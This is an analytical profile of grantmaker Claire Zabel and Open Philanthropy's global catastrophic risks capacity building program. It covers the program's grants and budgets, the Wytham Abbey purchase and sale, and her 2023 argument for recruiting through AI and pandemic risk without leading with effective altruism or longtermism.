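# Claire Zabel and Open Philanthropy's capacity building program

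## Zabel's role and the program she took over, 2015 to 2021

Claire Zabel is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco. For several years she ran its program for bringing people into work on global catastrophic risks, and she now leads its team on short AI timelines, the possibility that AI will transform society within a few years. The organization was called Open Philanthropy when Zabel built the program, and it announced its new name on November 18, 2025, in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

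Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, by Stanford's philanthropy center, PACS. They have relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's staff to find and judge grants. Other donors came late. They supplied a little over $100 million in 2024, while the organization has directed more than $4 billion since its founding, according to the press release announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

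Zabel's program grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many people in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future, where most people may live, is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Introducing the risk from AI in a 2022 lecture, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, spoke of an event that "could destroy the entire future." A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of worldwide disaster, including disasters that humanity would survive. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. A person can want to prevent such a pandemic without holding any view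 about the far future.

Funders can reduce these risks through direct work, meaning research, policy or engineering on the problem itself, or through capacity building, which increases the number and skill of the people working on it. For example, a grant to a laboratory developing antiviral drugs pays for direct work, while a grant for a university course that leads some of its students into such laboratories builds capacity. Zabel calls direct work "object-level" and calls recruiting and support "meta." Capacity building is harder to evaluate because its benefit arrives years later, through the careers of people who might have chosen the same path anyway.

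### Early career and the 2017 biosecurity talk

Zabel earned bachelor's and master's degrees in Earth systems at Stanford, where she researched the science, ethics and governance of solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. She introduced herself on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, while still a master's student. At the time, she was also working at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and hoped for a career in government.

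Zabel joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in August 2015, according to an older staff profile from the organization. The current profile from Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*, lists her as a research analyst at GiveWell before she joined Open Philanthropy. Both profiles probably describe the same job, since Open Philanthropy did not separate from GiveWell until 2017.

Some of her earliest forum comments concern a problem that her program would later face on a large scale. Other members of the movement had proposed that a recruiter take credit for all the good that a recruit goes on to do. Zabel objected that the recruit normally claims the same good, so the movement would count it twice. She argued that if most recruits were "EAs-in-waiting" who just needed to hear the ideas, the recruiter deserved credit only for the time saved. She estimated that introducing a donor with a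 fairly ordinary income to the movement a year sooner was worth one or two lives saved. She also wanted the movement's survey to keep asking people how much they donated, because the answers would show whether effective altruism changed behavior at all.

In 2016 Zabel argued publicly against ethical offsetting, which means making up for a harm you cause by doing something good, such as donating to an animal charity after eating meat. She thought it focused people on their own conduct, even though much of the world's suffering isn't caused by anyone, and that it steered money to charities that matched the harm rather than those that did the most good. She granted that offsetting was better than nothing, and worried that her argument could make people careless about the harm they do.

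Zabel first made this kind of case to a live audience about biosecurity, in a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference. She explained Open Philanthropy's view of what it called global catastrophic biological risks. It was concerned with events worse than either world war or the 1918 influenza, with deaths in the hundreds of millions or billions, because only something of that size seemed able to derail civilization. Ebola and Zika, though terrible for the people they struck, did not qualify. Her best guess was that deliberate attacks posed the largest risk, accidental releases from laboratories a smaller one, and natural outbreaks the smallest.

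Zabel ranked natural outbreaks last mostly because of the historical record. No natural disease has wiped out humanity, disease has rarely driven other mammals extinct (she knew of one confirmed case), and modern medicine can produce vaccines and treatments. Humanity's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the opposite, but the evidence from other mammals doesn't have this problem. Zabel herself raised the objections that travel now spreads disease around the globe and that an interdependent economy may be more fragile than older ones were. She also conceded that deliberate attacks have little precedent either, so her ranking depended on a forecast about technology: gene editing was improving, synthetic DNA was getting cheaper, and governments could not keep up with either. She described her overall assessment as preliminary.

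The audience knew AI risk better than biological risk, so she compared them. Biological risk seemed to her the smaller threat to the far future. Working on it also offered less to gain, since the best possible outcome is that nothing happens, while AI that turned out well could greatly increase human capabilities. She thought the danger in biology came mainly from people who meant harm, and the danger in AI more from researchers who had good intentions or were just curious. She pictured a few laboratories having most of the capability in AI, whereas millions of people might end up able to do something quite destructive with biology. But defenders in biology can prepare countermeasures without anyone else's cooperation.

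Zabel said that until very recently, biosecurity specialists had treated discussion of events with more than a million deaths as "kind of taboo," partly because scarce funding pushed them toward smaller and more frequent outbreaks. Lack of money, she said, had also driven people out of the field and made it hard for young people to enter. She therefore wanted effective altruists to enter the field, and thought they would bring concern for future generations, a willingness to rank priorities openly, and some skepticism toward established methods. She pointed them to policy and the biomedical sciences, and warned that they would have to be comfortable doing a lot of work without sharing it widely, because publication could increase the risk.

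When asked whether Open Philanthropy needed strategists or laboratory specialists, Zabel said both, and that she expected specialists to matter more in the long run. She told a questioner with a background in machine learning that she did not know how someone with that background could contribute, because she had never seen anyone try. She suggested getting a master's degree or doctorate in a related field, or applying directly to an organization such as the Center for Health Security, then Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grantee. She closed the talk by asking anyone interested to come and tell her what was stopping them.

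### The program and its grants

Zabel oversaw Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team in 2018 and 2019, and again in 2023 and 2024. Coefficient Giving's profile lists her as leading the capacity building program from 2018 to 2024, but she wrote in a March 2022 update on the forum that she took over in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had been working on the area part-time. A gradual handover would fit both start dates.

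Zabel took over a modest portfolio from Beckstead. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the $1,125,000 grant he recommended for 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, as one of "a small number of grants" to organizations expanding the movement. He also investigated a later grant of £2 million, then about $2.7 million, to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs various activities for the community. The area acquired a staff under Zabel, with Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joining her in 2020 and Asya Bergal in 2021.

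The program has had several names. Zabel wrote about the "Longtermist EA Movement-Building" team in a 2022 update and called the program "Longtermist EA Community Growth" in a later forum comment. Its present name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, dates from 2023, when Open Philanthropy listed the former name as "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)." Open Philanthropy had already used similar wording when it described Beckstead's grant to CEA as part of its effort to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk.

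Zabel described the program's purpose in 2022 as growing and supporting the pool of people "motivated and well-positioned to work on longtermist priority projects." Her team did not work on those projects directly. In the later comment, she said it judged each proposal by how far, per dollar, the grant would lead more promising people to focus their careers on doing as much good as possible in the program's priority areas. This test was narrower than asking whether a course was well taught or a conference well attended. It also explains why the program sometimes supported projects for reasons their founders did not share.

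Some of the largest grants went to career advice. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,457,284 for 80,000 Hours, which offers research and one-to-one advice to talented graduates aged 20 to 40. A year later it recommended two grants totaling $7.5 million for CEA. A panel, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, investigated these grants, rather than Zabel alone. She later joined the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that served as the legal entity for projects in the movement, while also investigating Open Philanthropy's grants to it. She wrote that large funders commonly hold such seats, that the leaders of both organizations knew of her two roles, and that the foundation did not pay her.

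In February 2021 Open Philanthropy also committed about $1.77 million over two years to individuals early in their careers, for work or study related to the long-term future, with Stern as investigator. The program came to offer fellowships for organizers of university student groups, grants to academics developing new courses, and funding for translations of writing on AI safety and related subjects.

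Events were another category. Zabel cited her team's survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, which found that in-person events had strongly influenced many of them, particularly events where newcomers met experienced people working full-time on a topic. The finding is useful, but the survey covered only people who had stayed interested. It therefore can't show how many others attended similar events and lost interest, or how many respondents would have become interested or involved without the events.

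In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a $250,000 grant to Stanford University, Zabel's old university, for student education about global catastrophic risks. Zabel was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposal and makes the case for it. The money went to Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course together called "Preventing Human Extinction" and planned to add student research and a speaker series.

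Open Philanthropy then recommended a grant six times as large, $1.5 million over two years, to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The grant was again for Luby and Edwards, and Zabel again investigated it. Good Ventures dates the award to January 2021. It covered student fellowships, research, help with careers, speakers and support for faculty. Zabel also investigated two smaller grants. One was $210,000 to a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for the stipends of SERI's summer research fellows. The other reimbursed SERI up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, to hand out at its conference. Including the earlier grant, the four total just under $2 million.

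In *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, assessed the initiative as a possible "talent pipeline." The charity thought the work could plausibly persuade some students to devote all or part of their careers to existential risks, but warned that results would come slowly and be difficult to measure.

The program's budget grew much faster than evidence of that kind could accumulate. Zabel reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. In 2022, the team had committed more than $65 million by March 10. She cautioned that a few unusually large grants had pushed up the 2022 figure, that some terms were still open, and that a fairly small share was for regranting, in which other people receive the money and choose the final recipients.

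Committed amounts can also exceed the money spent. In September 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to CEA for an incubator of longtermist projects. About nine-tenths of it, $451,264, was returned in March 2023, so Good Ventures now lists the grant at $48,736.

Zabel put limited weight on the totals. She thought that even among grants good enough to fund, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, so doubling the budget could add a great deal of good or rather little. She reported the totals because they were easy to report and she believed they roughly tracked growth in the number of worthwhile projects. By then her team was spending less of its time judging proposals and more creating things to fund.

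## Why she held that people were scarcer than money, 2021 to 2022

Claire Zabel explained this shift in her March 2022 update. In her experience, most direct projects on longtermist priorities lacked people who shared their aims and were well suited to the work. Open Philanthropy took the same view when it advertised jobs on her team that spring. It described a "funding overhang," meaning that donors had more money than good projects were ready to use. It cited estimates that only 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide were significantly engaged with effective altruism, and thought the number should be far larger. It also thought that if transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) was close, a delay of a few years could matter a great deal.

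Zabel noted that the funding available to the movement had grown vastly in a few years. She suspected from talking to other funders that more would become available if they saw clear gaps to fill.

She had also grown more confident in the grants she was already making. She knew the main grantees well by then, and thought a funder learns much less from evaluating an organization for the fifth time than for the first. Her team's research suggested that past grants had brought in promising people at a reasonable rate.

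Her conclusion depended on the funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant must reach. The best alternative use of the money sets the bar, so the bar falls when money becomes plentiful and the best projects already have enough. Zabel inferred that grants like her earlier ones were now well above it, so more scrutiny would rarely change her decision to make them. Weaker projects that she had never considered might now qualify. She concluded that the limit on good giving was the time of the few people who could find or create things to fund.

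For the same reason, she thought borderline grants weren't worth agonizing over. If a grant is worth about as much as the next best use of the money, a wrong decision loses little value. She acknowledged that a closer look could show a borderline grant to be excellent or harmful, but thought this was rare.

The argument is weaker if "people" means anyone willing to help. Zabel reported that organizations in the movement still had many more applicants than jobs, even as they competed for the most promising applicants. The shortage was therefore of the fairly small group of people these organizations wanted to hire, and recruiting would relieve it only by reaching more people of that kind. She also thought good direct work could attract people as effectively as recruiting. A new idea gives other researchers questions to work on, and a new organization creates jobs for people who could not have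 founded one. She said she would become much more pessimistic about her team's work if the community's growth did not start to pick up within a year or two.

Some evidence came from an open call for outreach and community-building projects that Zabel and Asya Bergal published in 2021. Rose (2022) reported in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* that the call had drawn about 94 applications, about 24 of which seemed unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism. Open Philanthropy funded 25 of the other 70, rejected 28 and referred 15 to other funds. The grants totaled more than $5 million, averaged roughly $200,000, and paid for a new magazine, an essay contest about *The Precipice*, a summer program for young debaters, and translations into Portuguese and Japanese.

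Rose wrote that the number and quality of applications, rather than money, limited the program, and that this would remain true "for the foreseeable future." The forecast about money held for three months, but the low number of usable proposals supports Zabel's claim that people were scarce.

### The survey of 2020

Some of the research behind Zabel's confidence is unpublished. The published part almost certainly includes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020, which she managed and her colleague Eli Rose wrote up. Zabel cited a survey in favor of in-person events, and she described its respondents in nearly the same words that Rose used in *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021), so the two surveys are very probably the same.

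For the survey, Rose and Zabel asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do unusual amounts of good. They invited 242 people and offered each $200 to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and 217 of them responded.

Respondents first described what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and chose the four most important factors. They then rated how much each of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them. Rose calculated the results both by counting every respondent equally and by giving extra weight to those whose careers the advisers thought most valuable.

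Among the 34 items, organizations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 percent. On a separate measure that included conversations and other personal contact, these received about 30 percent of the credit. 80,000 Hours and CEA, two of the program's largest grantees, were among the items that did well on every measure. University groups mattered more than other local groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the credit that went to groups.

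Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest. On the main scale, the best effort scored about 40 times as high as the worst, and none received more than a tenth of the points. This result favored funding a range of projects over searching for one exceptional one. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and on average thought 16 would have been better. Zabel's update described plans for more work with high-school students.

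The survey is good evidence that these projects mattered to people whom Open Philanthropy already valued, but much weaker evidence about what her team's money achieved. About half of the factors respondents put in their top four, such as a supportive family, had no clear connection with effective altruism. The scores did not account for what each project cost. Rose warned that the survey recorded mainly success stories. He also thought most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, before Zabel took over the program and its spending multiplied.

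### Paying more to save time

Zabel concluded that her team should usually put time-effectiveness (the good achieved per hour of scarce skilled labor) ahead of cost-effectiveness (the good achieved per dollar). She compared career advice with scholarships. When Open Philanthropy funds 80,000 Hours, each career change takes a moderate amount of money and a lot of an adviser's time. A scholarship takes far more money to make the same career attractive and affordable, but needs no adviser.

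An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that advising costs $5,000 and 10 hours of skilled staff time for each person who changes career, while a scholarship costs $50,000 and 2 hours. Advising is ten times better per dollar, and the scholarship is five times better per hour. If an hour of staff time is worth *w* dollars, the full costs are:

- Advising: 5,000 + 10*w*
- Scholarship: 50,000 + 2*w*

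The scholarship costs $45,000 more and saves 8 hours, so its total cost is lower only if an hour is worth more than $5,625. At $1,000 an hour, advising costs $15,000 in total and the scholarship $52,000. At $10,000 an hour, advising costs $105,000 and the scholarship $70,000.

Zabel had no estimate she trusted of what an hour was worth in dollars. She wrote that in an ideal world she would convert time into dollars and compare total costs, and that counting hours was a rough guide to whether time or money mattered more in her situation. This leaves her argument open to challenge, because the extra spending is justified only if the hours saved are extremely valuable, and their value depends on how much money is available to buy other things.

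Ben Pace, a reader on the forum, took her to mean that the scholarships did too little good per dollar to meet the funding bar and were justified only by the good they did per hour. Zabel disagreed. She thought that many of them did enough good per dollar to meet the bar, even though they were less cost-effective on average than advising, because 80,000 Hours could not usefully absorb unlimited money. If it could, she might want to fund the scholarships only for the good they did per hour. She expected the distinction to matter more to someone choosing what to work on. For example, mentoring a few promising people for a low salary might do more good per dollar than setting up a large advertising campaign for an existing piece of writing, but less good per hour.

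### Mistakes she named and mistakes she feared

Most of the mistakes Zabel listed in the update were failures to act quickly. She thought she should have hired more people sooner, and with less certainty that each would work out. For too long, she had judged existing grants by their impact per dollar and asked grantees for too much information. She wished she had argued harder for promising bets when the evidence was thin. She also tended to take on too many projects, which kept her staff from concentrating on the ones that deserved full-time effort. She attributed some of this to worry about her reputation and a reluctance to face painful outcomes, such as a grant that went badly or a hire who had to leave.

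When a reader asked about the hiring advice, she said it applied only to her own team, which she thought had been far more cautious than most. She usually told inexperienced founders the opposite. In her view, they underestimated how much people differ in ability and assumed that a task would be done well once it was assigned to someone.

But she feared that in the future her team would favor grants with impressive numbers or famous names attached over more targeted work with exceptionally promising people. The risk would increase as the team grew, because she would have to rely more on metrics and other people's judgment. Another reader, Miranda Zhang, worried that a small community would come to rely on reputation, since trusting a familiar name takes less effort than investigating an unknown applicant. Zabel agreed that this needed close attention. A policy of saving grantmakers' time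 makes the problem worse, because it leaves less time for those investigations.

She also distrusted her own reasoning about AI. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told her that catastrophe was very likely and that most or all research on preventing it had little hope of success. Much of their case made sense to her when she examined it, but it also frightened her. She noticed herself "flinching away" from it, partly because, if it was true, someone in her position could do less good. She thought it often made sense to plan for the futures in which one can help most, but she worried that she might miss difficult ways to help in other futures, or do harm in them.

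### Wytham Abbey

In November 2021, four months before the update, Zabel's team made a large bet of the kind she wished she had backed more often. It committed most of the money for the Effective Ventures Foundation to buy Wytham Abbey, a 15th-century manor house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. Good Ventures lists two grants totaling £17,324,697, about $23.2 million, for the purchase, renovation and running of the house.

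Zabel, who investigated the grant, later said that the funding overhang had shaped it. Her team had too few grantmakers and was looking for more ways to spend. It was experimenting with saying yes by default to requests that were ready to go and fit its priorities, and with giving people outside the team some influence over funding. One of these people was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had proposed the venue. He and his wife also contributed a small part of the cost.

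Part of the case for owning a venue was that it would save time. Zabel's grantees ran dozens of events a year, and the number was growing fast. Good venues booked up early, and organizers discovered faults in some rented ones only after guests had arrived. They also had to learn the layout of each new building and move equipment in and out. Renting near the movement's main centers often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event, while cheaper places farther away were harder for busy professionals to reach.

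The price looked less alarming to Zabel's team because the charity could resell the house, so the team treated the real cost as somewhere in the low millions of dollars. She wrote that a financial loss would not have surprised her, but that losing most of the investment had seemed unlikely.

She told Cotton-Barratt about her doubts at the time. He was driving the purchase but did not want to manage the house over the following years, and renovation might take more money and time than he forecast. She also wondered whether the process was moving too fast to establish what the property was worth, and whether he had thought through how many events it would host and what kind. These doubts were reasons to investigate further, but a policy of saying yes by default discouraged that.

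The purchase caused an outcry on the forum in December 2022. One critic said that Cotton-Barratt's defense could have been almost word for word the same if the house had cost a tenth or ten times as much, and asked for the calculation that justified this price. Others thought it hypocritical for a movement that preached value for money to buy a stately home. Open Philanthropy had still not published a page about the grant more than a year after committing the money. It normally aimed to publish one within three months of the first payment, and Zabel blamed the delay on a backlog.

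Zabel investigated the grant while she and Cotton-Barratt were trustees of the charity that received it. A commenter with 12 years' experience in nonprofits was astonished that one person could hold both roles for a grant of this size. He did not accuse her of bad faith, but said a colleague could have handled the investigation. Another commenter replied that Zabel gained nothing personally and that funders take board seats partly to learn things that help them judge later grants, but he still thought Open Philanthropy should have disclosed the arrangement from the start.

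The defense is stronger against the suspicion of private gain than against the worry about judgment. A board member knows the charity better than an outsider but is less likely to challenge a fellow member's plan, and the doubts that most needed testing here were about such a plan.

Zabel regretted that Open Philanthropy's discussions of how the purchase would look had focused mainly on how it would reflect on Open Philanthropy as the funder. She thought she should have made the effect on the wider community a larger part of those discussions. She had seen the house as a resource for people working on existential risk, and had not thought enough about how it would look for a charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism to own it. She still believed that funders should rarely reject a good grant because of appearances, since that habit is hard to contain and can prevent a lot of good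 work.

By then the overhang was gone. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable arm had promised large sums to the field, had filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Zabel wrote that with so much less money available, she did not know whether her team would make the grant again. She thought it was too early to say whether the house would be used enough to justify its cost. She also thought a similar project might still be worth funding after more careful work on its finances and planned use.

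The collapse also put pressure on her as a trustee. Two of the charity's five British board members, Nick Beckstead and the philosopher William MacAskill, had ties to FTX's charitable arm and withdrew from decisions about it. Zabel described the board as "somewhat underwater," and said her position was particularly difficult because the same events created urgent work for her at Open Philanthropy. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, closed an inquiry into the charity in May 2024. It found weaknesses in governance, but concluded that the trustees had tried to correct them at the earliest opportunity.

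Effective Ventures decided in 2024 to close the venue and sell the house, as Rob Gledhill reported in *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*. Oliver Habryka criticized the sale, arguing that Open Philanthropy and the charity were protecting their reputations at the expense of useful work. Max Daniel, who had evaluated the venue for Open Philanthropy, replied that his recommendation rested mainly on cost-effectiveness. He had counted the rent that events saved, the events that would not have happened otherwise, and the benefits of a better setting. Together, these benefits did not justify the running costs under the new funding bar, though they comfortably would have under the bar in force before November 2022. Reputation was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three.

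Daniel's comparison gives Zabel's team some support, since it suggests the venue was worth running while money was plentiful. But it leaves out the money tied up in the building, which was the larger part of the bet. Alexander Berger, who had been co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, regretted not objecting to it because he had missed how an "effective altruist castle" would harm people who had no part in buying it. He did not mind that some grants looked worse once funding fell.

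The charity completed the sale on November 11, 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million, from the charity's accounts. The purchase price had been just under £15 million, as *Guy Raveh's Quick takes* notes. The house lost about £9 million, or 60 percent of its purchase price, not counting renovation and running costs. At the exchange rate of the original grants, that is about $12 million, several times the low millions in the team's model. Zabel had thought this outcome unlikely.

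Some of the loss came from timing. Effective Ventures lowered its asking price because the market for country estates was weak, and chose not to wait for a recovery. But large historic houses always have few potential buyers, and anyone relying on resale has to allow for a forced sale in a bad year. At the rents Zabel quoted, $12 million would have paid for between 120 and 400 events elsewhere. The charity had owned the house for only two years when it closed the venue.

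## The 2023 essay on recruiting without effective altruism or longtermism

In July 2022, while money was still plentiful, Zabel wrote a memo for a retreat proposing that more recruiters start with the dangers of AI and engineered pandemics. Recruiters tended to introduce effective altruism first, then longtermism, and only then these dangers. She referred to the memo so often that she published a lightly edited version on the forum on June 2, 2023, as *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*. She presented it as her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position, and said that by then she held most of its conclusions more strongly.

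A crux is a belief whose reversal would change the conclusion. Zabel claimed that someone could reject effective altruism and longtermism, or find them dull, and still have good reason to spend a career preventing catastrophe.

She credited two posts from earlier in 2022. In February, Neel Nanda (2022) argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that two claims justify most of what the movement does in practice: AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and biology has at least a 0.1 percent chance. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, cared more about people alive now than about distant generations and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but this made almost no difference to what he worked on. He wanted introductory courses to argue for the two claims and drop most of the moral philosophy,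 because each extra step in a strange argument is another chance to lose the listener.

In April, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made a similar point about slogans in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He cited a forecast of a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 might therefore die from it, along with everyone they know. He thought that first asking such people whether they value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves was a poor way to get their attention. He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagreed about what to do.

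Nanda was still describing a route into effective altruism, while Zabel hoped to reach people who would do the work for reasons unrelated to it and might never join the movement.

### The case for starting with the danger

Zabel reasoned that once people accept that dangerous technology may arrive soon and that the risk is large, ordinary motives are enough to make them want to reduce it, without a theory about future generations. Her version of the message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people were being reckless with technology, and that trying to stop this is good and noble. She pointed out that many of the most popular stories are about saving the world, which suggested to her that common morality already approves of doing so.

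Accepting effective altruism and longtermism requires more, including a willingness to go against one's feelings and to think very far ahead. Zabel worried that some able people found these ideas too utilitarian or too philosophical, or weren't drawn to the idea of being a do-gooder. The word "longtermism" also suggested sustainability and distant problems, which is misleading if the worry is about the next few years. She thought these people would nod along and then do something they found more exciting.

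This is the least supported part of her case, because she said only that she sometimes saw hints of it. People who lose interest are hard to identify, and her team could not count them in its 2020 survey.

Zabel was more confident that people inside the movement overrated the route they had taken themselves. She thought they were used to it, had built their institutions around it, and assumed that what had convinced them would convince others. They also enjoyed the company of the people it attracted, and some had gained status through their skill at philosophy and might be reluctant to see that skill matter less. "We need to win on these problems," she wrote, and she thought that mattered more than spending time with like-minded people.

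To expose the habit, she proposed what she called a reversal test. If the movement's members forgot how they had recruited before and then saw the arguments that existential risks might be imminent, would they decide that the best way to get help was to teach people effective altruism and then longtermism? Zabel thought they would find the plan overly complicated, since recruits would have to accept one demanding set of ideas to arrive at another. The test is a good check on habit, but it leaves out the fact that recruiters in 2023 had courses, groups and advisers that had already brought in many people, and nobody had a comparable record with the alternative.

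Zabel thought the old approach had made more sense around 2012, when existential risks seemed less likely to arise soon, or at all, and a person often did need the philosophy to put them first. She thought her proposal would have been worth trying even then, but the case for it would have been much weaker. Since then AI had advanced quickly and visibly, and more respected people had argued that it might be hard to control. COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine and had shown respected institutions coping badly. She added that "maybe" Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and the war in Ukraine had accustomed people to sudden upheaval. The memo had simply listed these changes, but by 2023 she thought AI progress outweighed all the others.

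She also had reasons unrelated to how many people each message attracted. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism when she was fairly confident that they would end up working on a specific set of risks. Newcomers who thought they had found an accessible way to be a good person could feel let down when they discovered how much of the movement was aimed at an elite. Naming the risks at the start would make this disappointment less likely.

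Zabel also considered fairness to the movement's other causes. Some people working on global health or animal welfare felt that the focus on existential risk hurt their reputations and took over shared spaces, such as the main conferences. She thought that if this was true, people focused on existential risk should try hard to be cooperative, and that separate brands might help. Separation could also suit people whose needs conflict. For example, a researcher who wants to discuss insect sentience freely can make it harder for a colleague to look respectable in the US government.

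Her proposal was fairly modest. She wanted more courses, videos, books, events and personal conversations centered on existential risk, and many experiments with different messages and styles. She guessed that "a medium-sized reallocation" away from recruiting through effective altruism would be good to try for a few years, but gave no figure. She was unsure about building rivals, such as a separate forum for existential risk, to institutions that work best when everyone uses the same one. She explicitly opposed ending recruitment through effective altruism, which she expected to keep attracting excellent people and wanted to keep strong.

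### Where longtermism still changes the answer

Whether longtermism is a crux depends on the question. The following example is invented and is not Zabel's. In a world of 8 billion people, one possible disaster would kill everyone and another would kill 90 percent. The total disaster would kill 0.8 billion more people, which makes it only about 11 percent worse if only present people count. Suppose the total disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the partial one has a 2 percent chance, and a funder can afford to eliminate only one of these risks. Suppose also that 100 billion people will live in the future as long as somebody survives.

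| What the funder counts | Expected lives saved by preventing the total disaster | Expected lives saved by preventing the partial disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 80 million | 144 million |
| Present and future people | 1.08 billion | 144 million |

Both ways of counting give strong reasons to act, but they lead to different conclusions about which disaster to prevent. People therefore don't need to accept longtermism to have good reason to enter the field, though whether they accept it can change what they should do there.

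A reader called Arepo pressed this point in the comments on Zabel's essay. He thought that she, Nanda and Alexander had all blurred existential risk with global catastrophic risk. In his view, recruiters would be telling people that they wanted to save them and everyone they love, and then revealing that they had little interest in nuclear war, runaway climate change or anything else that would kill 90 percent of people but not everyone. He wanted them either to work more on those disasters or to be explicit about which causes they put first. Zabel's essay partly answers him, since one reason she wanted a broad introduction was to teach the difference between the two kinds of risk. But her own pitch relied on the fear of dying, which applies to both. Nanda had said more directly that the distinction matters a lot to a longtermist, but that he personally didn't care about it as much.

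Another commenter, Vanessa, is a good example of the person Zabel hoped to find. Preventing an AI catastrophe is her life's mission, yet she is not a longtermist and is unsure whether she counts as an effective altruist. She values herself and the people around her far more than strangers, and her main reason for the work is that otherwise "we are all going to die." She said she considered a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of humanity about as bad as extinction, whereas a longtermist would think it far less bad. She was also happy to recruit people who simply found the mathematics interesting. Because she already reads the forum, her example doesn't show how many people like her exist outside it.

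In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also made an economic case against needing longtermism, applying the method that US agencies use for road safety. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 5 percent for nuclear war, 3 percent for engineered pandemics), they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1 percent per decade, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents.

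They then considered a ten-year package of measures costing less than $400 billion, and assumed that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Their calculation ran as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
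- At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today.

On cautious assumptions, the package's benefits exceed its costs, even though the calculation ignores the lives of foreigners. Most of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The weak point is the size of the risk reduction, which Shulman and Thornley judged plausible but could not measure. Their best guess was 0.5 percentage points, and on the same assumptions the costs would exceed the benefits if the reduction were less than about 0.06 percentage points.

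Governments will pay millions of dollars to save a life, but effective altruists have cheaper options. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it would save at least 25 million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of up to $16,000 each. At 0.1 points, the cost could be $80,000. Alexander assumed that the best global health charities could save 7,000 lives for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. The cheapest parts of the package might match that, but a donor who cares only about present people could reasonably choose the charities. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) bases its opposing case on this difficulty. One reader replied there that a perfectly consistent philosopher would face a dozen equally awkward questions, such as whether extinction is partly good because it ends animal suffering, and that for most people longtermism is no more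 decisive than those other questions.

This objection is weaker against Zabel's argument than it would be against a donor's. Most of her potential recruits were choosing between AI safety and some other interesting job, rather than between AI safety and malaria nets, so the danger to their own families could be reason enough to choose AI safety.

Shulman and Thornley also identified where longtermists would still set different priorities. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance of one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1 percent. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save present lives but a less efficient way to protect the far future. Refuges that would let a few survivors rebuild civilization protect the far future more efficiently but are a poor way to save present lives. Some members of the movement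 have since gone further than Zabel and argued that people should spend much less time debating longtermism and more on whether particular actions have predictable effects. They still accept that work on making the far future better, beyond ensuring that humanity has one, probably does depend on longtermism.

### Objections and her answers

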